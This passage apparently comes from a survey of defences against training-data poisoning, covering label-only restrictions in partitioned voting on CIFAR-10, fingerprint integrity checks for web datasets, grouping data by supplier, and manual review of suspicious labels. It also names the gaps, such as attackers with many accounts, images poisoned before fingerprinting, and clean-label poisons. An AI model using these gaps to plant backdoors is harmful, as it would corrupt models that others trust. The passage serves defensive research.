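Some measures avoid this conflict because they don't judge an example by how unusual it is. The simplest is to restrict what outsiders can change. When Levine and Feizi split CIFAR-10 into 50 parts, the predictions for half of the test images withstood 9 changes if attackers could alter anything and 25 if they could alter only labels. The vote's accuracy was also higher with the label-only restriction, at 90.89% rather than 70.16%. The restriction requires someone to vouch for every image. Controlling only the labels is less useful against the strongest attacks, because the one by Feng and colleagues worked almost as well with true labels.

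Provenance records show where each example came from and whether it has changed since. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, six web datasets adopted integrity checks that compare each downloaded picture with a stored fingerprint. These checks need few resources and stop a later owner of the web address from swapping the picture. They also reject pictures that someone has innocently resized, and they can't help if the picture was already poisoned when the dataset's maintainers recorded its fingerprint.

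Records of who supplied each example could also greatly reduce the lead that voting needs. Levine and Feizi assign examples to parts by their pixels, but their argument would still hold if all the data from one supplier went into the same part. A supplier could then change only one network's vote, however many poisons it contributed. Withstanding 250 poisoned documents from a single supplier would take a lead of more than two votes instead of more than 500. The guarantee would hold only up to a certain number of malicious suppliers, so an attacker with many accounts or web domains could still defeat it. The parts would also differ more in content, which would probably reduce accuracy.

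Checking ambiguous examples by hand is practical, at least for small datasets. In CIFAR-10, He and colleagues found only about 100 images near the boundary with their target class. If the other classes are similar, a reviewer would have about 1,000 images to check, which would take roughly two hours. But ambiguous images may be the wrong ones to check, because the label-only backdoor that Dey and Islam studied relied mostly on trucks that looked nothing like deer.

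It therefore makes more sense for a person to check images whose labels contradict those of similar images. Some of these will be genuine but rare, such as a reindeer sign, which a person can recognise and keep but an automatic filter might discard. This check would miss clean-label poisons.
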